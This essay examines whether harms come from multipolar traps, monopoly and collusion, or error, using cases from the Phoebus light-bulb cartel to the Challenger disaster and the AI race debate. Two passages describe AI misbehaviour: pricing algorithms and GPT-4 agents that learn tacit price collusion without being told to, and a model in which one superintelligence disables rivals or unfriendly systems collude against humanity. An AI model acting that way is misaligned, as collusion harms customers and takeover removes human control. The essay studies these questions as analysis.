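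If a share *x* of the population holds back, and the others' growth rate is higher by *g*, then *x* falls at a rate of *gx*(1 − *x*). With *g* constant at 10% per generation, a share that starts at 99% falls to 1% after about 92 generations, even if nobody changes their mind.

The older terms leave out this selection, which an observer can check for. Volunteers who pick up litter in a park do work that other visitors don't, but they can keep doing it for years, so theirs is a collective action problem without a trap. In a trap, the careful competitors should give in or disappear, and the newcomers should be less careful than those they replace. If the careful ones hold their share of the market year after year, the older terms are enough.

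The decline isn't inevitable even in theory. Wilberg acknowledges that restraint can survive if the same players meet repeatedly or deal mostly with their neighbours. In a later post he adds that it can also survive if players can choose their partners. But as one commenter pointed out, choosing careful partners doesn't protect anyone when the harm is global. An AI that killed everyone would kill the careful developers and their partners too, so preventing it would take penalties, rewards or some other change to the payoffs.

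### Villains and incentives

The best argument for keeping the concept is that people without it tend to blame someone for every problem. A contributor to LessWrong wrote that people often look at a problem and see a "villain-shaped hole". They may reason, for example, that many people are homeless and can't pay the rent, that landlords set the rent, and that landlords must therefore be behaving badly. Someone who knows about traps can consider another explanation before blaming anyone. The contributor thought that people who set out to fight villains often make things worse.

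Another reader objected to the housing example. Homeowners benefit when homes are scarce, and politicians know that many homeowners vote to keep them scarce. Studying the whole system may reveal real opponents with incompatible interests. The original contributor agreed but doubted that people would discover this by looking for villains, because they would blame landlords for high rents and overlook the homeowners who protest against new building. Neither landlords nor homeowners are obviously in a trap, since both benefit from high prices.

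Alexander drew a related distinction, which he credited to a commenter, in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with everyone arguing in good faith over how to diagnose an ill society. Conflict theorists treat it as a war between groups with opposing interests, in which arguments are mostly weapons. Alexander thought mistake theory was generally more useful, though less confidently than before, and he admitted he had dismissed conflict theorists too easily.

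The fish farmers don't fit either description well. They agree on the diagnosis, so teaching them water chemistry would change nothing. They also all want the lake clean, and if they drove out the worst polluter, whoever bought the farm would face the same choice. LessWrong's reference page *Conflict vs Mistake* defines mistake theory more broadly, as the view that people are bad at achieving common goals. The lake fits that definition, but the definition groups traps with errors, which need different remedies. Even a trap involves some conflict, because the owners still have to settle who pays and who holds out. Ngo's Carl also worries that people who blame Moloch have only replaced a human enemy with an abstract one, and may still expect one decisive act to solve the problem.

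In *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025), Alexander observes that villains need to coordinate too. Take someone who earns $1 million a year and would save $50,000 from a tax cut. If a million other rich people are already campaigning for it, one more makes almost no difference, so a purely selfish person wouldn't join them. Anyone who blames a whole class for an outcome should therefore explain why its members acted together. This gives little reason to clear AI companies of blame, however, because Alexander makes an exception for people as powerful as Elon Musk, whose support could decide the matter. A leading AI developer with only a handful of competitors may be in the same position.

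The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a finer classification than villains against incentives in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He sorts the causes of society's failures into three groups:

- The people who decide don't benefit from deciding well.
- The people who decide can't get, or can't trust, information that somebody else has.
- Everyone is in a bad Nash equilibrium, and no one can improve matters by moving alone.

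His main example is infants who need intravenous feeding. For decades hospitals used a formula whose fat came from soybean oil. In one trial of babies who already had liver damage, 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 on fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. One character in the book concludes that people must be cowards and psychopaths. Another answers that hardly anyone knew, and that those who did had no way to make their warning stand out from all the false ones.

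Multipolar traps are only one kind of bad equilibrium. Yudkowsky imagines a better version of the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Buyers and sellers would all gain if they moved to it together, but the first to arrive would find nobody there. This is a coordination failure but not a multipolar trap, because the people who stay on Craigslist haven't given up some shared value to get ahead of the others.

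### What would count against a trap

Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide, not yet regulated, that raises their yields but makes their customers ill, and he expects them to use it. Mowshowitz answers that poison doesn't keep turning up in coffee. A defender of Alexander can reply that regulators, customers or spare money must have held the growers back, since the original essay allows for such limits. By that reasoning, the growers are in a trap whether or not they poison the coffee, so we learn nothing about the coffee business by calling it a trap.

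To make a prediction, the defender has to say in advance where the brakes on competition will fail. The defender might predict, for example, that they will fail among coffee growers with thin profits whose buyers never test the beans. Clean coffee from those growers would then count against the theory. In his essay on conflict theory, Alexander raises the same difficulty about his own proposal that people choose political positions that make them feel good. He asks whether this could explain any position at all, and answers that such theories need historical detail and can't be perfectly simple. That is reasonable, provided that at least some of the details are specified before the event.

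Several observations would suggest that a particular case isn't a trap. One is that a competitor held back alone and did not suffer for it, provided it wasn't just rich enough to absorb the loss. Another is that a company keeps cutting the same corners after its last serious rival has gone. A third is that the parties oppose a rule that would bind them all equally.

The value of such evidence depends on deciding beforehand what it would mean. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is in a trap. The investigator expects a trapped company to oppose an equal rule 20% of the time, and any other company to oppose it 80% of the time. If the company opposes the rule, the chance that it is trapped falls to 20%. But if the investigator is willing to say that trapped companies oppose such rules as often as other companies do, perhaps because competition forces them to please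 their investors, the estimate stays at 50% whatever the company does.

A company caught in a coordination failure may still object to a rule because it is badly drafted, or because the company doubts that anyone will enforce it against its rivals. It should then be willing to say what rule it would accept. A company that objects because it is ahead and expects to win is not caught in a coordination failure.

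## Harm from monopoly and collusion

A company can treat people badly because it has no serious rival. Suppose one farm supplies all the fish in a town. Each fish costs $2 to raise, and at a price of *p* dollars the town buys 1,200 − 100*p* fish a day. Several farms competing hard would push the price down towards $2, and the town would buy about 1,000 fish a day. A lone farm makes the most money by charging $7. It sells 500 fish a day for a profit of $2,500, and families who would have paid $4 for a fish go without.

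The farm has market power, a seller's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing its customers to rivals. It could also use that power to sell staler fish at the old price, or to never improve anything. No competitor pushed it into using this power, and it doesn't want an agreement that would stop it.

A cartel can get the same result with several sellers. If two farms agree to charge $7, each sells 250 fish and makes a profit of $1,250. If one secretly drops its price to $6.90, it takes the whole market and makes $2,499. The farms are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the owners on the lake were, but here the town is better off if they fail to cooperate. Like an honest pact, this kind of collusion usually needs a way to notice cheating and a way to punish it.

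### Adding a competitor

One possible way to distinguish harm from monopoly or collusion from harm caused by a race is to consider the effect of adding one more independent competitor. Harm from monopoly or collusion should lessen, while harm from a race should get worse, as it does in most models that divide AI development among more firms. For example, a second fish farm that stays out of any cartel lowers the price of fish in a town, but another farm on a lake that already has a thousand adds its waste to everyone's water.

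The early history of electric lighting comes close to a real trial of the test. In 1883 Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan merged their British lamp businesses into one company, Ediswan, which used its patents to sue competitors. According to van Gompel's *Light Bulb*, lamps in Britain cost almost three times the European price during Ediswan's near-monopoly, and work on better filaments halted. When Edison's basic patent expired in 1893, many foreign lamps entered the British market, often better as well as cheaper. The expiry also freed everyone to use the invention, so the entry of new sellers wasn't the only change. But continental Europe had many sellers and much lower prices throughout, which also suggests that a lack of competition kept British prices high. Van Gompel adds that some of the monopoly's profits went into extending the electricity network.

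The test works only if the newcomer is independent and customers can switch to it. If it joins the cartel, or if customers can't leave the old supplier, the harm will continue and the test will wrongly indicate that the monopolist isn't causing it.

The result also depends on how much competition there was to begin with. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 firms listed in London. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their fitted curve peaks at an average margin of about 5%. It implies roughly 36% fewer weighted patents than at the peak in an industry with margins of 10%, and 31% fewer in one with margins of 1%.

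Their explanation is that more competition encourages evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages firms that are behind. Suppose two evenly matched firms each earn 40 when competition is mild, and either would earn 60 by pulling ahead. Innovating is then worth 20. If fierce competition cuts their earnings to 10 each and the leader's to 50, innovating is worth 40, because competition reduces a leader's earnings less than those of evenly matched firms. A laggard that earns nothing and can only hope to draw level would gain 40 by innovating under mild competition, but only 10 under fierce competition.

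Competition and innovation also affect each other, which could distort the comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes from outside the industries, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found much the same curve.

The curve complicates the test in two ways. If the harm is slow progress, a new competitor could make it worse in an industry where competition is already fierce, even without a trap. If the harm comes from hasty development, a new competitor might reduce it by persuading laggards to give up. Anyone using the test therefore has to specify the harm and how strong competition already is. Patents are also a poor measure of safety, since a firm can innovate quickly and test badly.

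### The light-bulb cartel

Between 1926 and the financial year 1933–34, the average life of standard light bulbs from dozens of factories around the world fell from 1,800 hours to 1,205. A household would have needed about 50% more bulbs for the same hours of light.

A race to the bottom in quality could seem to explain this. Buyers can't tell how long a bulb will last, so a maker who saves money on the filament can undercut a careful one. The careful maker then has to do the same or lose its customers, and eventually every brand has a bad reputation.

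In 1924 the leading light bulb manufacturers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, signed a convention that set up a supervisory body called Phoebus. The American company General Electric took part through foreign subsidiaries. Phoebus divided the world into zones and assigned manufacturers and production quotas to each. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) quotes the historian Markus Krajewski on how Phoebus controlled how long bulbs lasted. Factories had to send samples regularly to a central laboratory in Switzerland. If the bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard for their type, usually 1,000 hours, the factory paid a fine. A table from 1929 listed the fines in Swiss francs by the number of excess hours.

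The fines show that each maker, left alone, would have sold longer-lasting bulbs to win customers. In a race to the bottom, Phoebus would not have needed to punish a firm for selling a better bulb, because the firm would already have been losing money. When some members tried to sell longer-lived bulbs designed for higher voltages, Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to an executive at General Electric's international arm. He called this "a very dangerous practice" that hurt the members' turnover, and recalled their "very strenuous efforts" to leave long-life lamps behind.

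The makers argued that a shorter life allowed brighter light. They were right about the physics, because a hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but evaporates sooner. As a rough rule, doubling a bulb's life reduces its light by about 10%. At an assumed 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, replacing a 60-watt, 1,000-hour bulb with one that lasts twice as long would add about 33 cents of electricity every 1,000 hours for the same light, and save half the price of a bulb. An American 60-watt bulb cost 45 cents in 1922 and 10 cents in 1942, so the saving would have been at most 22.5 cents, which makes the short-lived bulb the better buy on these figures.

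Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission accepted a similar argument in 1951. In its report, quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, the Commission wrote that no bulb life was absolutely right, and it dismissed the charge that the cartel had shortened bulb life to sell more. It did not, however, clear the industry of collusion. Members of the British manufacturers' association supplied about 60% of the country's lamps, and the responsible minister told Parliament that they operated arrangements that restricted competition (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 1951 vol 493 cc20-3W*, 1951).

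An American court had been less forgiving in 1949. It agreed that a bulb's life and brightness were linked, but pointed to General Electric's plan to make a torch bulb last for one set of batteries instead of two. The company's staff had estimated that this would raise sales by about 60%. General Electric replied that the new bulb would be brighter and cheaper to use. The court found that profit had been the company's main concern, and that the power to decide how long everyone's bulbs lasted was itself a sign of monopoly.

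Krajewski replies to the defence that the makers researched shorter lives but did not look for bulbs that were both bright and durable. The fines are also hard to reconcile with the defence, because if buyers were better off with 1,000 hours, makers could have printed the life and brightness on the box and let people choose. The agreement is beyond dispute, but its effect on the average household's lighting bill is open to debate. An independent maker would have given buyers a choice, whichever bulb was better value.

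### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Phoebus left letters and tables of fines. Software that sets prices may be able to collude without leaving any.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The basic version had two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices, saw only the prices from the previous round, and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most over time. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

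Once the pricing programs' behavior had stabilized, they usually captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices rose back to their earlier levels. Cartels use this pattern of punishment and forgiveness to stop members from undercutting each other, so it suggests collusion, whereas high prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

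The researchers also, in effect, ran the add-a-competitor test. The programs earned 85% of the extra profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Adding sellers helped customers, as expected when the harm comes from collusion, but even four sellers kept prices well above the competitive level.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which few real markets would allow, but language models don't need that many. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own earlier notes, and was told to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected these prices, which were higher when the instructions included a warning against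 undermining profitability than when they included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In their notes, agents wrote about wanting to avoid a price war.

The German petrol market provides real-world evidence with a useful comparison group, stations without a nearby competitor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins did not rise at adopting stations without a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay, lone stations should have gained too. More likely, the software weakened competition.

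Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires an agreement, and courts have held that firms do not make one merely by watching one another and keeping prices high. Two pricing programs that learn to do the same thing may therefore cost customers as much as a cartel would, yet not violate Section 1.

### Why online platforms get worse

The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for the decay of online platforms and used it as the title of a 2025 book. In his account, a platform first treats its users well. Once they can't easily leave, it favours advertisers and sellers at their expense. Once those businesses also depend on the platform, it worsens terms for them too and keeps the gains. Doctorow argues that companies have always wanted to do this but used to be constrained. He blames the change on mergers that removed competitors, weak regulators,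 laws that keep outsiders from building tools to help users leave, and tech workers having less power to refuse to take part.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, blames too much competition. Platforms depend on users' attention, and each person has only so many waking hours. If one app adds endless scrolling or autoplaying videos, the others lose users' time until they copy it. Harris calls this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". It would be a multipolar trap if the companies would rather compete in a less corrosive way.

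Market power and competition explain partly different harms. A search page full of advertisements, or a marketplace that takes a growing cut from its sellers, looks like a result of market power, since users or sellers would leave if they had somewhere to go. Autoplaying videos hold people's attention, so a competing platform has reason to copy them even when users can leave. Both kinds of harm can appear in the same app.

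Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does compete for people's attention. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's claim that it held an illegal monopoly in social networking, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. The ruling weakens any claim that Meta currently has no rivals. But competition for people's spare time may do little to restrain the company, because someone whose relatives are all on Facebook can watch TikTok for an hour and still need Facebook to see family photographs.

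A researcher could test the two accounts by following one app across several countries as a strong rival entered some of them but not others. The researcher would record how many advertisements users saw per hour, what fees sellers paid, and how often the app sent notifications or played videos unasked. If Doctorow is right, advertisements and fees should fall where the rival enters, especially if users can take their contacts with them. If Harris is right, notifications and automatic videos should increase there. Minutes from the companies' meetings could also show whether managers defended changes because users had nowhere else to go, which would suggest market power, or because they feared soon losing teenagers to a rival, which would suggest a race.

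India's ban on TikTok in June 2020 shows why the comparison needs care. The ban removed a large rival overnight, so on Harris's account the remaining apps could have competed less aggressively. Instagram instead began testing its own short videos in India within weeks. But the ban also left millions of people looking for a new app, so it may have temporarily increased competition.

### Whom the talk of a race serves

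The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a related argument about AI. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) contends that the important question is whom AI gives power to, and that talk of a race helps the largest companies gain more of it. If the United States must beat China, the success of a few American firms becomes a national interest. Public money and cheap electricity for their data centres then look like defence spending, and an antitrust case or a privacy law looks like help for China. Promises about AGI have a similar effect, because they make present complaints seem small beside enormous future benefits.

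This is a serious objection to taking talk of a race at face value, but the race could still be real, since people can profit from describing a real danger. Arms manufacturers gained from fear of the Soviet Union, which did have thousands of warheads. If the objection is right, companies will invoke the race selectively. A company using it as cover would bring up China when a rule threatened its profits, but not when it could make money by selling to China. A company that truly feared a Chinese lead would support limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese laboratories even if it lost money as a result.

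The two diagnoses also imply different outcomes if the pressure eased, for example because Chinese developers fell five years behind. If the race explains why American companies resist safety rules, much of their resistance should disappear, but if the cause is concentrated power, they would find another reason to resist.

### When the remedies conflict

Policies meant to curb a race between AI developers can strengthen a monopoly. A government that cut the number of leading developers from six to two might reduce the pressure to skimp on testing, but the remaining two could charge more, collude more easily and put more pressure on the government. Parts of the industry are already highly concentrated. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has nearly a monopoly on making advanced chips, and the Dutch company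 ASML on the most advanced machines for making them.

Breaking up the largest AI developers would reduce their market power but add more competitors to the race. A government could instead leave the number of developers unchanged and require them all to meet the same safety standard, which takes away the reward for cutting corners without removing any competitors.

Developers could also make a pact among themselves, but antitrust law may get in the way. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to stop developing a dangerous model looks like a restriction of output. Felstead examines four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed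 in 2023. In each, developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop if any model fails | Considerable; a court might condemn it outright |
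| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, whose warnings bind all | Some; an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The voluntary pause carries the least antitrust risk of the three versions that developers could arrange without a new law. It might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma developers would need something more binding, such as the contract, which a court might find illegal.

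Felstead thinks most other cooperation on safety is probably lawful, including reporting accidents and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. But companies may hold back because they can't be sure. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and even favorable guidance would not stop private parties from suing. Felstead considers remedies including new guidelines that expressly protect safety research, and a legal exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, like the one that already covers cybersecurity threats. An existing law on joint research gives some protection, but it doesn't cover restrictions on output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, follow a transparent process and end after a limited time.

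These conditions matter because a safety pact can look a lot like the Phoebus cartel. In both, competitors agree to hold back a better product, send samples to a central laboratory, and penalise any member whose product exceeds the limit. But a pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when the developer fixes the fault protects outsiders, whereas one with no stated trigger, whose members also discuss prices and release dates, would mostly protect the members.

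A more basic disagreement is whether a world with one AI power would be safer than a world with several. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour several, in an argument about superintelligent systems that act on their own. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values and one defeats all the rest, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive instead, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to join coalitions, as small countries do.

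How well having several AI systems protects humanity depends on how many of them need to be friendly. Suppose ten systems survive, each with an independent 10% chance of being friendly. There is a 65% chance that at least one is friendly, a 26% chance that at least two are, and only a 7% chance that at least three are. If people need three allies out of ten, they would do better with a single system and its 10% chance. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because developers who use similar methods may make the same mistake, in which case ten systems offer little more protection than one. The unfriendly systems might also collude.

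Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that several superintelligences might fight long wars with humans as civilian casualties, and that a single system could be safer if such wars were likely enough. They tentatively prefer having several.

They also model when one system would end up as the only powerful one. The first system to become powerful tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the second system's delay in arriving plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the second arrives 15 days later and needs 3 days, it is safe from an attack that takes 30 days to prepare but not from one that takes 6. The more projects there are, the shorter the delay is likely to be. A government that reduced the number of projects to ease competition could therefore make it easier for the first system to disable the others.

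## Harm from error

Suppose one of the fish farmers has laid his intake pipe beside his waste outlet without realising it. His own waste now costs him $400 a month in dead fish, not $1. He runs no filter because he believes it isn't worth $300. As soon as somebody shows him where the pipe is, he will buy a filter, whatever his 999 neighbours do.

Harm from error is harm that the actor would have avoided with correct information or a working organisation. The test is whether giving accurate information to one actor alone would end the harmful conduct. In a trap, the conduct would continue. Steve knew exactly what his waste did to the lake, and he still gained $299 a month by switching off his filter.

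The information has to go to only one actor because a public warning, besides correcting any mistake, may convince each competitor that the others will stop. In a stag hunt, that is enough to end the harm even if nobody had the facts wrong.

### The northern cod

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. The closure put 30,000 people out of work, according to Owens in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* People often tell the story as a tragedy of the commons, in which each crew catches all it can because another crew would take whatever it left.

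That fits the 1960s well, when fleets from many countries fished the same waters and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. But in 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, which gave it control of most of the grounds. From then on, one government set the limit for most of the catch, but the fishery still collapsed fifteen years later.

Canada's limits were too high partly because its scientists relied on how much cod the commercial boats caught for a given effort. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) explain that this catch rate rose while the stock was shrinking. If a stock falls to a quarter of its size but the survivors crowd into a quarter of the area, a boat that finds them catches as much in an hour as before, and more with better equipment. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, describe two ways such errors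 contribute to overfishing. Inflated estimates lead to high catch limits, and optimistic long-term forecasts encourage a larger fleet than the fish can support. A later study, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, cautions that researchers had not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data, and re-examines the one about catch rates.

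A skipper who had learned the true size of the stock in 1985 would probably have kept fishing, since other boats would have caught what he left. But if the fisheries minister had lowered the limit, most of the fish would have stayed in the sea. So whether the harm counts as harm from error depends on whether the minister would have acted on better information.

Something close to a trial of this happened in 1989. Government scientists sharply cut their estimate of the cod stock, and their usual rule implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The minister allowed 235,000, only a little less than the 266,000 of the year before. The public was also imperfectly informed. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents non-scientific influences on what the fisheries department released about the cod.

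By then the government knew that the catch limit was risky but kept it high to protect jobs, so ignorance was no longer the main problem. This could still be seen as a commons problem, with competition shifting from fishing to lobbying, because every port and company gained by pressing the minister for a larger share. That may be right, but it differs from the competition in the usual story, and changing the number of boats would not have affected it much. The commons explains the damage before 1977 and error explains much of the overfishing in the 1980s, but neither is enough to explain the last three years.

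The argument over short-term gains has continued even though the size of the northern cod stock is no longer uncertain. Paul Regular, who leads the government's assessment of the stock, put it at about 524,000 tonnes in January 2025 and described it as stable since 2017. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *northern cod quota controversy* reports those figures, along with the complaint that the government had favoured a few people over a chance to rebuild the fishery.

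### Accidents in organisations

An organisation can do harm even when nobody in it makes a mistake that looks serious at the time. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They also inferred from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

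Perrow argued that such accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody has thought of, and tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might fail together and 161,700 groups of three. An extra alarm may help, but it is also another part that can fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others quickly. A company that lets many AI agents act on one another's work and on live websites may be both complex and tightly coupled.

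The information test is hard to apply here because nobody had the information before the accident, so the definition also mentions a working organisation. Other researchers have objected that aircraft carriers are also complex and tightly coupled, yet seldom have disasters. They credit constant training and letting junior staff stop an operation. If these researchers are right, more of these accidents are avoidable than Perrow thought. Either way, a plant with no competitors could still have such accidents.

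Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied a case in which the information did exist. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes the five years before the launch as a "normalization of deviance". Engineers first found O-ring damage in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again without trouble. When worse damage appeared, they did the same. Each safe return made the last anomaly look acceptable, until they expected damaged O-rings.

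The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers objected that O-rings had been damaged on warm days too, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The discussion left out the flights without damage. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA had recovered. This comparison could have been made from NASA's own records, and it would have made the case for waiting much stronger.

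NASA was in a hurry. It had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Vaughan concluded that its managers had followed their rules and believed the flight was safe, contrary to the common account that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her account, the schedule had affected their decisions earlier, by making it normal to keep flying while engineers studied a problem and by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop.

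Schedule pressure alone does not make an accident a coordination failure. NASA had a competitor for satellite launches, the European rocket Ariane, but waiting a few days for warmer weather would have done it almost no harm. The Challenger accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months. A manager who had seen the full temperature record and cared only about NASA's place in the market would have waited, regardless of what its competitor did.

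### The missile gap

Governments can also be wrong about whether they are in a race or who is winning. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the country was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that would soon leave them open to attack, and it became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

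A history written for the CIA, by Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compares the forecasts that American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
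| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The American analysts had seen the Soviet Union test its first ICBM and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few, because the missile was cumbersome and could not be kept fueled for long, and they were waiting for a better one. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth, so the Americans' assumptions were at fault as well as their data.

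Some evidence pointed to the mistake. As Parkinson and Potter recount, CIA analysts calculated that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sites outside the test range. The Air Force concluded that the sites were well hidden. This conclusion suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, but Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, believed that the Air Force was sincere.

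The search for evidence was itself risky. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was looking for missile sites, which ended the flights. Satellite photographs from that August onwards, and documents from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, gradually settled the matter. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a new estimate from September that the State Department later published, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force still disagreed, and thought there had been about 50 by mid-year.

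In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview from WGBH's archive, McNamara recalled that there had been a gap, but in America's favour. He said the United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

So only one side received accurate information, as the test requires, and it kept building. The commander of America's strategic bombers and missiles talked of 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force asked for 3,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, and the government bought them. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 would be enough. McNamara explained that new missiles took five to seven years to arrive, so he had to plan for the force the Soviet Union might have by then. He planned for something near the worst case. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he advised President Kennedy in December 1962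 to work out what the country needed "and double it and buy it".

Correcting the error probably kept the order below what the Air Force wanted. But satellites could photograph only what the Soviet Union had already built, so the fear of what it might build later remained.

McNamara later came to think that each side's missiles had driven the other's. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, but how much of this was a response to American missiles is uncertain. The September 1961 estimate already held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the "action-reaction" theory as a "portentous tautology". Still, in March 1963 the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that the Soviets were far from willing to accept inferiority and would try to offset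 America's lead. A country that overestimates its rival's arsenal and arms in response can therefore create a gap that the rival then tries to close.

### The bomb Germany was not building

The fear of a German atomic bomb had larger consequences. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they left their physicists with a modest reactor programme. That year the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

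In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project only because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of the year. His colleagues stayed and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States dropped two on Japan in August.

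A false belief helped to start the project, but correcting it did not end the work, which by then had other purposes, including the defeat of Japan. A correction in 1942 might have made more difference, before the factories existed and so many people had a stake in finishing, but nobody can be sure, since the United States was already at war with Japan. The country the Americans had raced against had dropped out, but their success led the Soviet Union to compete. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the small Soviet bomb project an urgent priority, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

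### The argument that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued for years that something similar could happen with AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the American security think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind was less dangerous for countries than believing in a race, because that belief would make them all rush out unsafe systems.

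By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this line and largely agree with it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They do not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has also not acted consistently as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

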